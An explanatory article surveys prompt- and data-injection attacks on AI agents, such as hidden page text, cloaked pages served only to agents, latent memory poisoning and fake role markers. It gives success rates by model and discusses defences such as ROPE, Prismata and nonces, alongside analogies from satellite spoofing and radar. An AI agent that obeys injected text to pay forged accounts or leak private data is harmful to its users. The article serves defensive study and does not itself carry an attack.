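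The most successful strategy, which worked in 4.3% of attempts, was to imitate the model's own reasoning so that the model seemed to have already decided to take the harmful action. Telling the model to stop thinking critically worked in 4.1%, and promising rewards or threatening punishment worked in 4.0%. One participant's template presented the situation as a simulation with a control panel. With small changes, it worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

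Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 successful attacks to see how well they transferred between models. About half worked against the weakest models, Qwen3 VL (53%) and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%), but only 2.5% worked against Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had originally worked against Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against the other models, depending on the model, while none of the attacks that had originally worked against Qwen3 VL succeeded against Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which model the victim uses would therefore do well to develop attacks against the most robust model available.

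### Pages that show agents something different

In the competition and in the attacks by Choi and colleagues, a person who opened the right email or comment could have seen the attacker's text. Attackers can often hide their text, because people look at the finished page while many agents read the underlying code, which can contain text that people don't see. *AI Agent Traps*, a Google DeepMind survey by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, lists several hiding places: comments in the page's code, labels meant for screen readers, text in the same colour as the background, and text positioned outside the visible area. It cites a test by Verma and Yadav (2025) on 280 web pages, in which instructions hidden in the code altered the models' summaries 15% to 29% of the time.

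An attacker can also supply a font that shows a person different words from those the model reads, because a font file determines which shape is displayed for each character code.

A website can also single out AI agents for attack. Franklin and colleagues describe work by Zychlinski (2025) on servers that examine a visitor's browser settings, network address and behaviour for signs of an AI agent. The server sends people the normal page and sends agents one that looks identical but contains an attack. A supervisor who opens the same address to check what the agent saw will therefore find nothing wrong. Franklin and colleagues point out that a rule requiring agents to identify themselves would let attackers target them without having to detect them first.

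An agent that works from screenshots avoids text hidden in a page's code, but attackers can still deceive it through images. They can make slight changes to an image's pixels that a person would not notice but a model interprets as an instruction. They can also use plainly visible elements. *LoginTrap* (2026), a paper on phishing attacks against web agents, lists pop-ups, banners and advertisements among the visual routes, along with a separate group of attacks that rely on deceptive interface design, much as scams aimed at people do.

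Removing hidden text is worthwhile but stops only some attacks. The page-reading tools that Choi and colleagues describe already discard invisible content, and the forged button worked because it was in a visible review.

### Poisoned memory

Some agents save notes and consult them in later sessions, so an attack can outlast the page or email that delivered it. Suppose that in March the clerk's agent reads an email saying that Harlow Print has a new bank account, and saves the account number in its notes on suppliers. There is no invoice to pay at the time. When one arrives in May, the agent looks up its notes and pays the wrong account. By then the email may no longer be in the agent's context, and the number looks like something the agent established for itself.

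Franklin and colleagues call this latent memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants data that looks harmless but becomes harmful when the agent later retrieves it in a particular situation. The clerk's case begins as false content, but if the note doesn't record where the number came from, the effect in May is closer to data injection. An attacker can also poison a document collection that agents search. The main difference is that the agent doesn't have to write anything down first.

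### Six kinds of trap

Franklin and colleagues define an agent trap as content designed to misdirect or exploit an agent that encounters it. They sort traps into six classes by the part of the agent's operation that they target. Hidden text and poisoned memory belong to different classes.

| Class | Target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content injection | Perception | A command in a part of the page that people cannot see |
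| Semantic manipulation | Reasoning | Authoritative-sounding praise that tilts a product summary |
| Cognitive state | Memory and learning | A false note that the agent uses weeks later |
| Behavioural control | Action | A command to find private data and send it to the attacker |
| Systemic | Groups of agents | A signal that sends many similar agents after the same scarce resource |
| Human-in-the-loop | The human supervisor | Output from a compromised agent that exploits the supervisor's biases |

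The classes overlap, as Franklin and colleagues acknowledge. A hidden command to send private data to an attacker belongs to both the first and fourth classes. A forged record can corrupt what an agent perceives, what it remembers having done and what its supervisor sees, so data injection does not have a class of its own. The taxonomy is more useful for showing where an attack might occur than for choosing a defence, because that choice depends on the kind of mistake the model makes.

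It also covers attacks on several agents at once, which the clerk's example leaves out. For instance, an attacker could split a harmful instruction into harmless-looking fragments that only make sense when several agents combine what they have read. It is less clear how realistic such attacks are. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps* quotes Franklin as writing on X that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks, but the paper itself describes systemic and human-in-the-loop traps as more theoretical than the others.

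### Attacks on products in use

In October 2026, criminals hid instructions for email agents in fake invoices. Most other public examples of instruction injection come from researchers looking for flaws. According to ITPro, researchers found a way to inject instructions into ChatGPT Atlas within days of its release. OpenAI later gave the browser a new model trained against such attacks and set up a faster process for finding and fixing flaws.

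Newer models can still be deceived. In a July 2026 blog post, *The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 in Claude Code*, veganmosfet (2026) reported that Claude Code, running on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, could end up running untrusted code without asking. The agent had only been asked to summarise a code repository that contained a simple introductory file and nothing else. In two of ten runs, it inspected the code carefully and refused to run it, and in four runs the attack set off safety classifiers. veganmosfet thought Fable 5 was probably more robust than Claude Opus 4.8, which ran the code more reliably.

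### Results for newer models

Newer models have since replaced all those in the competition and in the tests by Choi and colleagues. Developers now often publish injection results in system cards, the testing reports that accompany new models. The figures below, for successive versions of Claude Opus, come from reporting by The Decoder on Opus 4.5 and by VentureBeat on Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, and from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

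| Model | Test | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, very strong attacks | 1 | 4.7% |
| | | 10 | 33.6% |
| | | 100 | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% |
| | | 200 | 78.6% (57.1% with safeguards) |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 1 | 7.03% (2.09% with safeguards) |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, general test | 15 | 5.5% |
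| Opus 5 | Gray Swan, general test | 15 | 2.0% |
| Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | not given | 0% |

Attackers are much more likely to succeed if they can try repeatedly. Against Opus 4.5, the measured rate of at least one success was 34% for ten attempts and 63% for 100. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.047)ⁿ, which is 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The measured rates are probably lower because some situations are much harder to exploit than others.

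The setting matters at least as much. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a coding environment, but when it operated a graphical interface, attackers eventually succeeded in most cases. Opus 4.8 had a worse coding result than Opus 4.6, which could mean either that the model was weaker or that the attacker was stronger.

Even so, recent models are harder to hijack. VentureBeat put the hijacking rate for Opus 4.8 in a browser at 31% before safeguards. The rate for Opus 5 was zero, but the two figures may not be comparable if the second includes safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes that model as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. A review of Anthropic's September system card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, also reports an improvement, and Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2.

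Even if the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of the situations an agent meets, zero successful attacks would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. But attackers don't choose situations at random, and they can keep looking for one that the test left out.

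## Does proving where a message came from protect the agent?

Invoice fraud would be harder if every message in the clerk's mailbox carried proof of who sent it. Authentication provides that proof, and civil satellite navigation now has a working example. On July 24, 2025, the European Commission declared the Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) service operational. It lets a receiver check that navigation data came from Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system. The cryptography is sound, but a receiver that uses it correctly can still report a false position.

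### How Galileo proves that its data is genuine

Each Galileo satellite broadcasts navigation data that describes its orbit and clock. To show that the data is genuine, Galileo adds a tag, which is a short number computed from the data and a secret key. Anyone with the key can recompute the tag and check whether it matches. But they can also make valid tags for false data, so Galileo can't simply give every receiver the key.

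Ordinary digital signatures avoid this problem because the key that checks a signature cannot create one. But they are long, and OSNMA has room for only 40 bits every two seconds, according to *Galileo OSNMA* (Fernandez Hernandez, 2025). A common type of signature is 512 bits long and would fill the channel for about 26 seconds.

OSNMA instead uses a method called TESLA, which keeps each key secret until receivers have already stored the tag. The keys form a chain. Galileo's operators pick a random key, K_N, and compute all the others from it with a hash function, a calculation that is easy to perform but practically impossible to reverse:

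Kᵢ = Hash(Kᵢ₊₁)

The satellites disclose the keys in the opposite order, starting from the low numbers. A receiver that already trusts K₅ can check K₆ by hashing it once, but nobody can work out K₆ from K₅ before the satellites release it. The satellites broadcast in 30-second blocks, and the usual sequence is as follows.

1. In one block, the satellite sends its navigation data, which the receiver stores.
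2. In the next block, the satellite sends a 40-bit tag made from that data and a key that is still secret.
3. In the block after that, the satellite discloses the key.
4. The receiver hashes the key repeatedly until it reaches a key it already trusts. The chain ends at a root key, K₀, which has an ordinary digital signature that the receiver checks with Galileo's public key.
5. The receiver computes the tag for itself from the stored data and the disclosed key. If the result matches the tag that arrived earlier, the data is authentic.

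Before step 3, an attacker has about one chance in a trillion of guessing a tag correctly. After step 3 the key is public, and anyone can compute a valid tag for any data. The receiver must therefore check that the tag arrived before the satellites disclosed the key, which requires knowing the approximate time from a source the attacker doesn't control. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Receiver Guidelines* (2024) require the receiver's clock to be accurate to within 30 seconds. A receiver with a less accurate clock can use slower tags, whose keys arrive 300 seconds later. If its clock is too inaccurate even for those, it must not use OSNMA.

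### Setting the clock back

Attackers who control a receiver's clock can defeat Galileo's authentication scheme, OSNMA. Wang, Zhang and colleagues showed this on two commercial receivers in *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation* (2025). A Septentrio receiver, which took the time from public internet servers, rejected recordings of genuine Galileo signals that were more than 30 seconds old. The team then falsified the servers' replies so that the receiver's clock matched the recording. The receiver accepted signals about 150 seconds old as authentic, and measured a difference of only 0.06 seconds between its clock and the signals. A u-blox receiver accepted a recording more than two days old.

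The team could also invent navigation data. Old keys are public, so once they had set the u-blox receiver's clock back, they could compute correct tags for false data and make the receiver report any position they chose. They used false positions that included one in the middle of the Atlantic, and false dates that included one in August 2023. The attack worked without breaking the cryptography because the attackers had chosen both of the times the receiver was comparing.

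These attacks are hard to carry out because the attacker must interfere with the receiver's time source as well as its radio signals. With the team's equipment, the forged signals worked reliably only up to four metres away, although a stronger transmitter could presumably reach further. The team recommends that receivers get the time over an authenticated connection and reject implausible backward jumps in time.

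### What Galileo does not sign

Even with a trustworthy clock, OSNMA authenticates the navigation data but not the exact arrival time of each signal, which a receiver also uses to calculate its position. According to the guidelines, a position calculated from authenticated data is therefore not itself authenticated. An attacker can pass the cryptographic checks by rebroadcasting genuine signals almost immediately, because the time rule tolerates errors of 30 seconds. A delay of microseconds is enough to distort a measured distance. This is why Psiaki and Humphreys rated signed messages low against simple replay in their comparison of defences.

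The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) acknowledges that OSNMA also does not protect against jamming or prevent spoofing, but helps receivers identify data that fails authentication. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) restricts the service to uses that are not safety-critical, unless certified or legally approved systems complement it.

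Field tests have been encouraging but limited. In *Galileo vs. spoofing* (2026), the European Space Agency (ESA) describes taking test vehicles to Jammertest, an annual event in Norway where participants test receivers against live jamming and spoofing. Receivers with OSNMA distinguished genuine navigation messages from maliciously altered ones. ESA gives no error rates. Altered messages should also be the easiest for a tag to catch, and a live replay would have been a harder test.

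Adoption has been quick, partly because the law requires it. Since December 2025, all newly registered trucks and buses in the EU have needed a tachograph with OSNMA, which helps authorities enforce limits on driving hours. According to the European GNSS Service Centre, Romania requires Galileo-authenticated positioning in new patrol vessels, and manufacturers have built OSNMA into timing receivers and a chip for small devices such as wearables.

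Tachographs are hard to protect because the driver may have the strongest motive to deceive them. A four-metre range limit would not stop someone sitting in the cab. A demonstration project for tachographs combined OSNMA with other anti-spoofing techniques, which seems wise. Galileo also plans a service that will authenticate the ranging signal itself.

### Signing what an agent reads

Web pages and emails already have some protection of this kind. When an agent opens a page over HTTPS, its software can use the site's certificate to confirm that it has reached the named domain and that nobody altered the page on the way. This protects only the connection, so a saved copy of the page carries no proof of where it came from unless the publisher signs the page itself. Many mail servers similarly use a method called DKIM to attach the sending domain's signature to emails.

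For images, video and audio, the main standard is Content Credentials, from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A camera or editing program attaches a signed record of how it made or changed the file, along with a fingerprint of the content that no longer matches if someone alters it. Anyone can strip the record out, so a missing record proves little. A camera that signs its photographs will also sign a photograph of a forged invoice, and the signature will be valid. Much like a replayed satellite signal, the record is genuine but may lead people to the wrong conclusion.

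Developers can sign tool outputs too. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) describes software that issues a signed receipt for each tool call. The receipt records the tool's name, the arguments, the time and a fingerprint of the output. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (2026) proposes linking each entry in an agent's history to the previous one, so that nobody can insert a past event or reuse an old request unnoticed. These measures would expose an attacker who tampered with the agent's records from outside.

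Data injection involves no such tampering. The forged email from the finance director was text inside a stranger's message, and the mail service really did return that message, so a signature over the whole output would be valid.

Signed memory has the same weakness. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) describes software that checks a signature on every saved note and drops forged ones before the model sees them. This stops an attacker from writing notes directly into the agent's memory, but it would not catch the false account number that the clerk's agent saved, because the agent wrote that note itself. The paper also warns that signing only the memory does not stop tool outputs from falsely claiming authority, so every untrusted channel needs its own check.

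### A stranger's comment on a genuine site

Suppose the clerk's agent receives Harlow Print's new account number and goes to the firm's website to confirm it. The site is genuine and its certificate is valid. On a page where customers can ask questions, a stranger who registered as "Harlow Accounts" the day before has posted the same number and written that the firm has changed banks.

If the agent concludes from the valid certificate that it has confirmed the number, it is treating three separate claims as one: that the site is genuine, that the comment's author is who the record says, and that the statement is true.

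The certificate proves that the page, including the comment, came from Harlow Print's domain, but it can't show whether Harlow Print wrote the comment.

How reliably the record identifies the author depends on how the site registers its users. If anyone can pick any display name, "Harlow Accounts" doesn't show who wrote the post. If the site verifies its staff and marks their posts in a field that other users can't edit, the mark is good evidence that a staff member wrote the post, unless someone has stolen a staff account. The agent must also read the mark from that field, not from a comment that imitates it. The fake maintainer's comment on GitHub, described earlier, worked because coding agents made this mistake.

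Neither check shows that the statement is true. If the firm's real accountant had posted the number, the agent would have good reason to believe it, but only because accountants usually know their employer's bank details and have little reason to lie about them. The same accountant could sign the inflated bill for leaflets. The signature would make the false amount more convincing, and its only benefit would be to show afterwards who sent the bill.

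### When the model misreads the label

Even perfect information about where text came from is useless if the model doesn't use it. The software that runs an agent always tracks which text came from the user and which from a tool, and only that software can insert the markers between them. If a web page contains an imitation marker, the software turns it into ordinary text. A simple program could therefore identify the source of every word without error, but language models tend to rely on other clues.

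In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined how the internal activity of four open models represents who is speaking. They trained a simple classifier on this activity, using identical passages inside different markers so that it could learn only the effect of the markers. Then they put real users' messages inside the markers for tool output. On average, the classifier still gave a probability of 76% to 88% that the text came from the user, and never more than 20% that it came from a tool.

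The confusion predicted whether the attack would succeed. Of 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a secret file, 2% succeeded when the injected command registered least strongly as the user's, and 70% succeeded when it registered most strongly.

Another experiment gives better evidence that style causes the mistake. Ye and colleagues wrote fake reasoning in the model's own style to justify harmful requests, and it worked in 61% of attempts. When they reworded the passages to remove that style but kept the argument, the success rate fell to 10%. Absurd arguments, such as that the model could help make cocaine because the user was wearing a green shirt, worked about as well as plausible ones.

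Anthropic already signs its models' reasoning so that its servers can recognise it when a developer sends it back, according to *Beyond Training* (2026). The signature protects genuine reasoning from alteration, but the model may still accept unsigned, fake reasoning on a web page based on its style alone.

Newer models make similar mistakes. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) inserted text into tool outputs to imitate the end of the tool's message and the start of a new user message containing a malicious request. Models sometimes refuse such requests whoever makes them, so the team also sent the same requests in real user messages for comparison.

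| Model | Obeyed the real user | Obeyed the fake user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% |

Opus 5 obeyed the impostor about as often as the real user, even though it resisted every attack in the 129 browser scenarios described earlier. Conditions were more favourable to the attacker here because the tools passed on the injected text without escaping any characters, and the attack was designed to impersonate the user. In a second test, where the injected tasks were harmless, the attack succeeded 72.5% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro and more than 95% of the time against every other model.

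Ye and colleagues concluded that style outweighs markers, but the later results suggest that this depends on the model. When Edelman and colleagues asked models whether a snippet came from a tool, misleading style hardly ever fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but fake markers did. GPT-5.4 was more susceptible to misleading style. Training a model to resist one trick did little to protect it against the other. After training against misleading style, Qwen3.5-27B still fell for imitations of its own markers.

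The team also built a detector that compares the model's internal representation of who is speaking with the true source, which the software has on record. It separated attacks from clean conversations almost perfectly on cases it had not seen in training. But it can only catch text that passes for a different role. A forged email record inside a tool output still looks like tool output, so the detector would probably miss it, and it cannot recognise false content.

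### Enforcing origin outside the model

A safer approach is to have ordinary software enforce the labels, so that the model's mistakes cannot authorise an action. Web browsers have long done something similar with the same-origin policy, which stops a script on one site from reading data on another. An origin is the combination of protocol, domain name and port number in a page's address.

Agents undermine this policy because they carry information between sites themselves. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes how researchers at the browser company Brave hid instructions in a web page and got Perplexity's Comet browser to fetch one-time passwords from a user's email, when the user had only asked for a summary of the page. In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested five browsers with built-in agents and found that all of them sometimes moved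 private data between sites, occasionally without any attack. Their remedy labels data with its source site, keeps the label as the agent processes the data, and asks the user before the agent writes it to a different site. It eliminated violations in their benchmark and added 2% to 6% to running time.

This protects secrets, but it would not help with the comment on Harlow Print's website. The comment and the firm's own price list share a domain, so they have the same label.

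*Prismata* (Villa, Tan et al., 2026) divides a single web page according to who wrote each part. A language model labels each part as the work of the site's developers, its users, marketplace sellers or outsiders such as advertisers. The model works inwards from the outer layers of the page's code, so it normally reads a heading such as "Reviews" before any of the reviews. Everything under that heading inherits its label and can't be given a more trusted one. Software then removes the parts that the task doesn't need and makes others read-only. In tests, this cut the attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7%. It also reduced the share of tasks that the agent completed without an attack from 29.9% to 26.6%.

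But if the task requires reading reviews, the agent still reads them. Villa and Tan explicitly exclude fake reviews that persuade an agent to choose the wrong product. In the clerk's case, Prismata could stop the comment from making the agent click on something unrelated, but could not determine whether the account number was right.

*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao et al., 2026) applies the idea to individual values, such as the account number in a payment. Before the agent reads any outside content, a language model decides from the user's request where each sensitive value may come from. The permitted sources are the request, an authenticated sender whom the user named, and protected records such as the user's past transactions. When the agent tries to make a payment, a conventional program, which no wording in an email can influence, checks that the account number appears in a permitted source.

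Under this scheme, proof of origin is not enough; the user must also have chosen the source. Ma and colleagues give the example of a signed advertisement, which may be authentic but has no authority over what the agent does.

Across four models on the AgentDyn benchmark, ROPE held attack success to 0.2–0.3%. With GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, attacks succeeded 49.6% of the time without a defence and 0.3% with ROPE, but task completion when there were no attacks fell from 46.7% to 36.7%. Using an optimising program to rewrite the attacks made almost no difference, as one would expect from a check that never interprets the attacker's words.

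A few attacks still got through. In one, the user asked the agent to summarise an article and send the summary to a colleague, Alice. The article contained an instruction to send Alice a phishing link, and the agent followed it. ROPE allowed the message because the user had chosen Alice as the recipient, and ROPE does not check what a message says.

ROPE can also refuse legitimate requests. In another test, with no attack, the user asked the agent to download an electricity bill and pay it according to the instructions inside. ROPE blocked the payment because the account number appeared only in the bill, and it treats the text of such a file as something that anyone could have written. The clerk would have the same trouble paying Harlow Print. A payment to the account already in a protected supplier database would go through, but one to a new number that appeared only in a PDF would not,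 even if the number did belong to the printer.

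## Does it help to be unpredictable to the attacker?

The forged email from the finance director works because the attacker knows in advance what a genuine record looks like. A radar that sends pulses at regular intervals has a similar weakness, because a jammer can predict when the next one will arrive. Radar designers responded by adding randomness that the opponent could not predict, and some agents now have the same kind of defence.

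### Random pulse timing

Suppose a radar sends a pulse every 1,000 microseconds, and an aircraft 30 kilometres away carries a jammer. The real echo returns after 200 microseconds. Once the jammer has measured the interval between pulses, it can transmit a copy 20 microseconds before the next pulse reaches it. The copy reaches the radar 180 microseconds after the radar sent that pulse, so the radar registers a target at 27 kilometres, 3 kilometres in front of the aircraft.

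Pulse jitter prevents this. *Electronic and Information Warfare* describes a radar that delays some pulses, chosen by a random number generator. If the delay is 50 microseconds, the jammer's early copy appears at 27 kilometres after an on-time pulse and at 19.5 kilometres after a delayed one, while the real echo stays at 30. A target that jumps this way is easy to reject. A steady false target therefore has to come from a late copy, which appears beyond the aircraft.

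Range gate pull-off needs only late copies, so jitter alone does not stop it. The next countermeasure is a leading-edge tracker, which responds only to the first return after each pulse. Even if the jammer responds in a tenth of a microsecond, its copy appears 15 metres behind the aircraft, and the tracker ignores it. The tracker still depends on jitter, because a jammer that could predict the pulses would transmit early so that its copy arrived first.

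Jammers can respond by using more power or longer pulses to hide the real echo. Receivers have a circuit, called automatic gain control, that lowers their sensitivity when signals are strong, so a powerful enough jammer can make the real echo too faint to register. A jammer can also send a pulse long enough to cover every possible delay, so that the real echo arrives during it. Against the radar above, this pulse would last at least 50 microseconds and cover 7.5 kilometres of range. Both methods hide the aircraft, but an operator is more likely to notice them than a false target that moves smoothly away.

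### Challenging an aircraft to identify itself

Air forces also need to tell their own aircraft from the enemy's. In early friend-or-foe systems, an aircraft transmitted a serial number or a code of the day, which an enemy could record and repeat. NATO's Mark XII, introduced in the 1960s, sends the aircraft a different challenge each time.

1. The radar sends a 32-bit challenge, which can take about 4.3 billion values.
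2. A friendly aircraft uses a secret key to compute a 4-bit response from the challenge, and transmits it.
3. The radar's equipment works out the expected response and compares the two.

A value used only once, like this challenge, is called a nonce, short for "number used once". According to *Protocols*, another chapter of Anderson's textbook, a nonce shows that a message is fresh. A recording of an earlier response would not work, because it answers a different challenge.

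Four bits allow only 16 responses, so one guess succeeds 1 time in 16. Longer messages would force the radar to send pulses less often and make it less accurate. The Mark XII instead sends 12 to 20 challenges in a series, and the chance of guessing twelve independent responses is

(1/16)¹² ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁵

or about 4 times in 10¹⁵. The original version left the final judgement to an operator. Its screen displayed each response at a distance from the centre that depended on how far it was from the expected one, so a friend's responses clustered in the middle and a foe's scattered. Even an operator who overlooked two wrong responses out of twelve would accept a guesser only about 5 times in 10¹¹.

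Friend-or-foe systems could also make aircraft easier for the enemy to track, because an aircraft's own transmission is much stronger than its radar echo. In January 1944, decrypted messages showed that the Germans were triggering the identification equipment on British and American bombers, which let them plot the bombers at twice the normal radar range. Some experts wanted to abandon the equipment. Later systems authenticate the challenge as well as the response, so an aircraft answers only its own side.

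### Relaying the challenge to a friend

The odds above apply only to an enemy who has to guess. An enemy can also pass the challenge to someone who knows the answer. *Protocols* tells a story from the war in Angola in the late 1980s, which Anderson heard from a South African air force officer. Cuban MiG fighters waited near the border until South African bombers were attacking in Angola, then flew openly into South African-defended airspace. When the air defences challenged them, the MiGs relayed the challenge to Angolan batteries, which transmitted it to one of the South African bombers. The bomber answered correctly, the batteries relayed the answer back, and the MiGs got through.

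The story may not be true. A former South African communications security officer told Anderson that the equipment did not yet use cryptography, and that crews always switched it off over enemy territory. Others told him that similar tricks mattered in Korea, Vietnam and the Middle East. Car thieves certainly use the technique. One relay near the front door picks up the signal from a key in the hall, and a second relay next to the car repeats it, which unlocks the car.

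Timing the response helps against a relay, because a relay can add delay but cannot remove any. If a correct response arrives within 20 milliseconds, someone with the key must be within about 3,000 kilometres. *Protocols* stresses that the response proves nothing more. Newer car keys use a radio method that measures their distance from the car to within 10 centimetres. Stronger encryption does not help against a relay, because the genuine key computes the response.

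### Random test signals

Factories and power plants face a version of the replay attack. Engineers became particularly interested in it after Stuxnet, malware that sabotaged industrial equipment. Sinopoli, in *TRUST Security Seminar*, describes an attacker who takes over a plant's sensors, records their readings while the plant is running steadily, and plays them back during the sabotage. The replayed readings look normal because a steady plant's readings look the same from one day to the next.

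The remedy that Mo and Sinopoli developed is to make today different by adding a small random signal to the controller's commands:

uₖ = uₖ* + Δuₖ

Here uₖ* is the command the controller would normally send at step k, and Δuₖ is a random change that the attacker does not know. Suppose the controller keeps a tank at 80 degrees and randomly raises or lowers the heater's power by 1%. The temperature should rise and fall very slightly in response. A recording contains the response to earlier random changes, so replaying it makes the residual, the difference between the measured temperature and the one the controller's model predicts, larger than usual. The drawback is that the tank's temperature is never quite steady. Kumar describes a related method for catching a sensor that reports false readings, which also depends on keeping the random signal hidden from the sensor.

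An attacker who can read the commands as the controller sends them can calculate readings that match. *Detecting integrity attacks on control systems* points out that earlier designs relied on the attacker being unable to do this, and proposes a more robust signal for cases where the attacker sees some of the commands. *Revisiting a Watermark Based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber Physical Attacks* also finds weaknesses in the original detector and proposes using several random signals.

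Shoukry, Martin and colleagues (2016), in *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors*, use random silences instead. Their method, PyCRA, protects sensors that emit energy and measure what comes back, such as radars and the magnetic sensors that measure wheel speed for a car's anti-lock brakes. It multiplies the sensor's normal output A(t) by a random switch u(t), which is either 1 or 0:

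B(t) = u(t) × A(t)

When the switch is at 0, the sensor emits nothing and should soon receive nothing. Any signal that remains must come from an attacker. An attacker who notices the silence will try to stop too, but no hardware stops instantly. In one example, the attacker's signal took two milliseconds to fade. The sensor's own signal took about 15 times as long, which could have hidden the attack. PyCRA predicted how the sensor's signal should fade and found the attacker's signal in the difference between the prediction and the measurement.

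An attacker also needs time to notice the silence. PyCRA can lengthen this delay by first weakening the sensor's output, which makes it harder to distinguish from noise. Halving the amplitude quadruples the delay. Repeating the silences also makes detection more likely. If an attacker has a probability α of being detected at each silence, the chance of detecting them within K silences is at least 1 − (1 − α)ᴷ. When α is 1%, this lower bound is 63% after 100 silences.

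### A nonce in the agent's records

PyCRA works because physics slows the attacker down. Nothing comparable slows an attacker who uses text, but the agent has a different advantage. Someone who emails the clerk must finish writing before the agent's software chooses a random number, whereas a jammer can receive a pulse before answering it.

ChatGPT Atlas uses this advantage. The forged "Read more" button described earlier works only if the attacker knows the number of the real "Buy now" button. Atlas instead gives each element an identifier such as ref_4af2b1c9. If the last eight characters are hexadecimal digits, there are about 4.3 billion possibilities, as many as for a Mark XII challenge.

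Choi and colleagues tested how well this works on the six models they had already attacked without a defence. For web pages, they replaced the numbers of buttons and links with random identifiers. For JSON records, they added a six-character nonce to every field name, so that "name" became "name_f7x9k2", and told the model to trust only fields with the correct nonce. They tried attacks with no nonce, the wrong nonce and the right one. In a separate test, they stripped quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from any text an outsider could write. The table gives the lowest and highest results among the six models. Accuracy is the share of questions the models answered correctly without an attack.

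| Defence | Attack success, JSON | Attack success, web pages | Accuracy, JSON | Accuracy, web pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3–43.3% | 33.3–100% | 81.2–84.8% | 97.8–100% |
| Nonce, attacker does not guess | 0–3.0% | 0% | 74.1–83.9% | 97.8–100% |
| Nonce, attacker guesses wrong | 0–1.5% | 0% | same | same |
| Nonce, attacker guesses right | 0–3.0% | 60–100% | same | same |
| Special characters stripped | 0–3.0% | 0–26.7% | 67.9–72.3% | 67.2–80.6% |

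In the web results, the attack never worked without the right identifier and usually worked with it, as one would expect of a secret. Using an identifier that the attacker knew was worse than using none. Without a defence, the attack already succeeded every time against two models. Against the other four, its success rate rose when the attacker had the right identifier, from 33.3% to 73.3% in the case of Claude Opus 4.5. The samples are small, but it is plausible that models take a random-looking identifier as a sign that an entry is genuine.

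With JSON, the attack failed even when the attacker had the right nonce, which secrecy can't explain. The instruction to check the field names, or the unusual names themselves, may have helped the models tell where one record ended and the next began. If so, much of the protection on JSON came from something other than unpredictability.

The nonce had little effect on accuracy. On JSON, Opus 4.5 fell from 81.2% to 74.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 83.9% to 78.6%, while the other models changed by less than one percentage point. Accuracy on web pages did not change.

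Stripping characters interfered far more with legitimate use. Models accept so many substitutes for the real punctuation that a filter has to remove a wide range of characters, including some that web addresses and file paths need. The clerk's agent might then be unable to follow a link to an invoice. On web pages, stripping also protected less well than a secret nonce, and more than a quarter of attacks still succeeded against Sonnet 4.5.

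### Why the nonce did less for a working agent

Those tests used single questions, such as who wrote the first comment. When Choi and colleagues added the nonce to a GPT-5.2 agent carrying out whole tasks, data injection still succeeded 28.7% of the time, down from 49.1%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 83.3% of tasks, down slightly from 86.5%.

Most of the attacks that still worked added a fake item to a list that the agent processed as a whole. Suppose the clerk asks how much the company has paid Harlow Print this year, and an attacker has put a forged payment in the text of one record. The forged payment has the wrong nonce or none, but the agent adds it to the total. The nonce did stop attacks where the agent had to look up a particular field by name.

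In the Mark XII, the expected response was computed by equipment that no reply could influence. Here the language model has to check the nonce, and it may fail to do so. Conventional software could reliably check every item, but it already has a record of what the tool returned, so it wouldn't need the nonce. If the task is a sum, it would be simpler to have the software add the numbers.

### Random delimiters and prompts

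A nonce can also mark the boundary around a block of untrusted text. If an agent always puts untrusted text between curly brackets, an attacker can type a closing bracket and continue as if outside the block. In *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025) pick a new pair of markers at random for each request and tell the model in the system prompt which pair to look for. Their system can also choose at random between several wordings of that prompt.

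They calculate the chance that an attack succeeds against an attacker who knows the full list of n marker pairs. Let p be the average chance that an attack works even with the wrong markers. Then:

P = 1/n + ((n − 1)/n) × p

With 100 pairs and p at 5%, P is 5.95%. With 1,000 pairs and p at 1%, it is about 1.1%. The first term is the chance of guessing, and a longer list can make it arbitrarily small. But P never falls below p, because a model may obey a command inside the markers even if the attacker never closed them, and choosing the markers at random doesn't make that less likely.

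Wang and colleagues tested the method on an agent that summarised text, trying each of 1,200 attacks five times on each model. The attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time against GPT-3.5, 1.9% against GPT-4, 4.3% against DeepSeek-V3 and 8.2% against Llama 3.3. Attacks that asked Llama to play a role succeeded 33.4% of the time.

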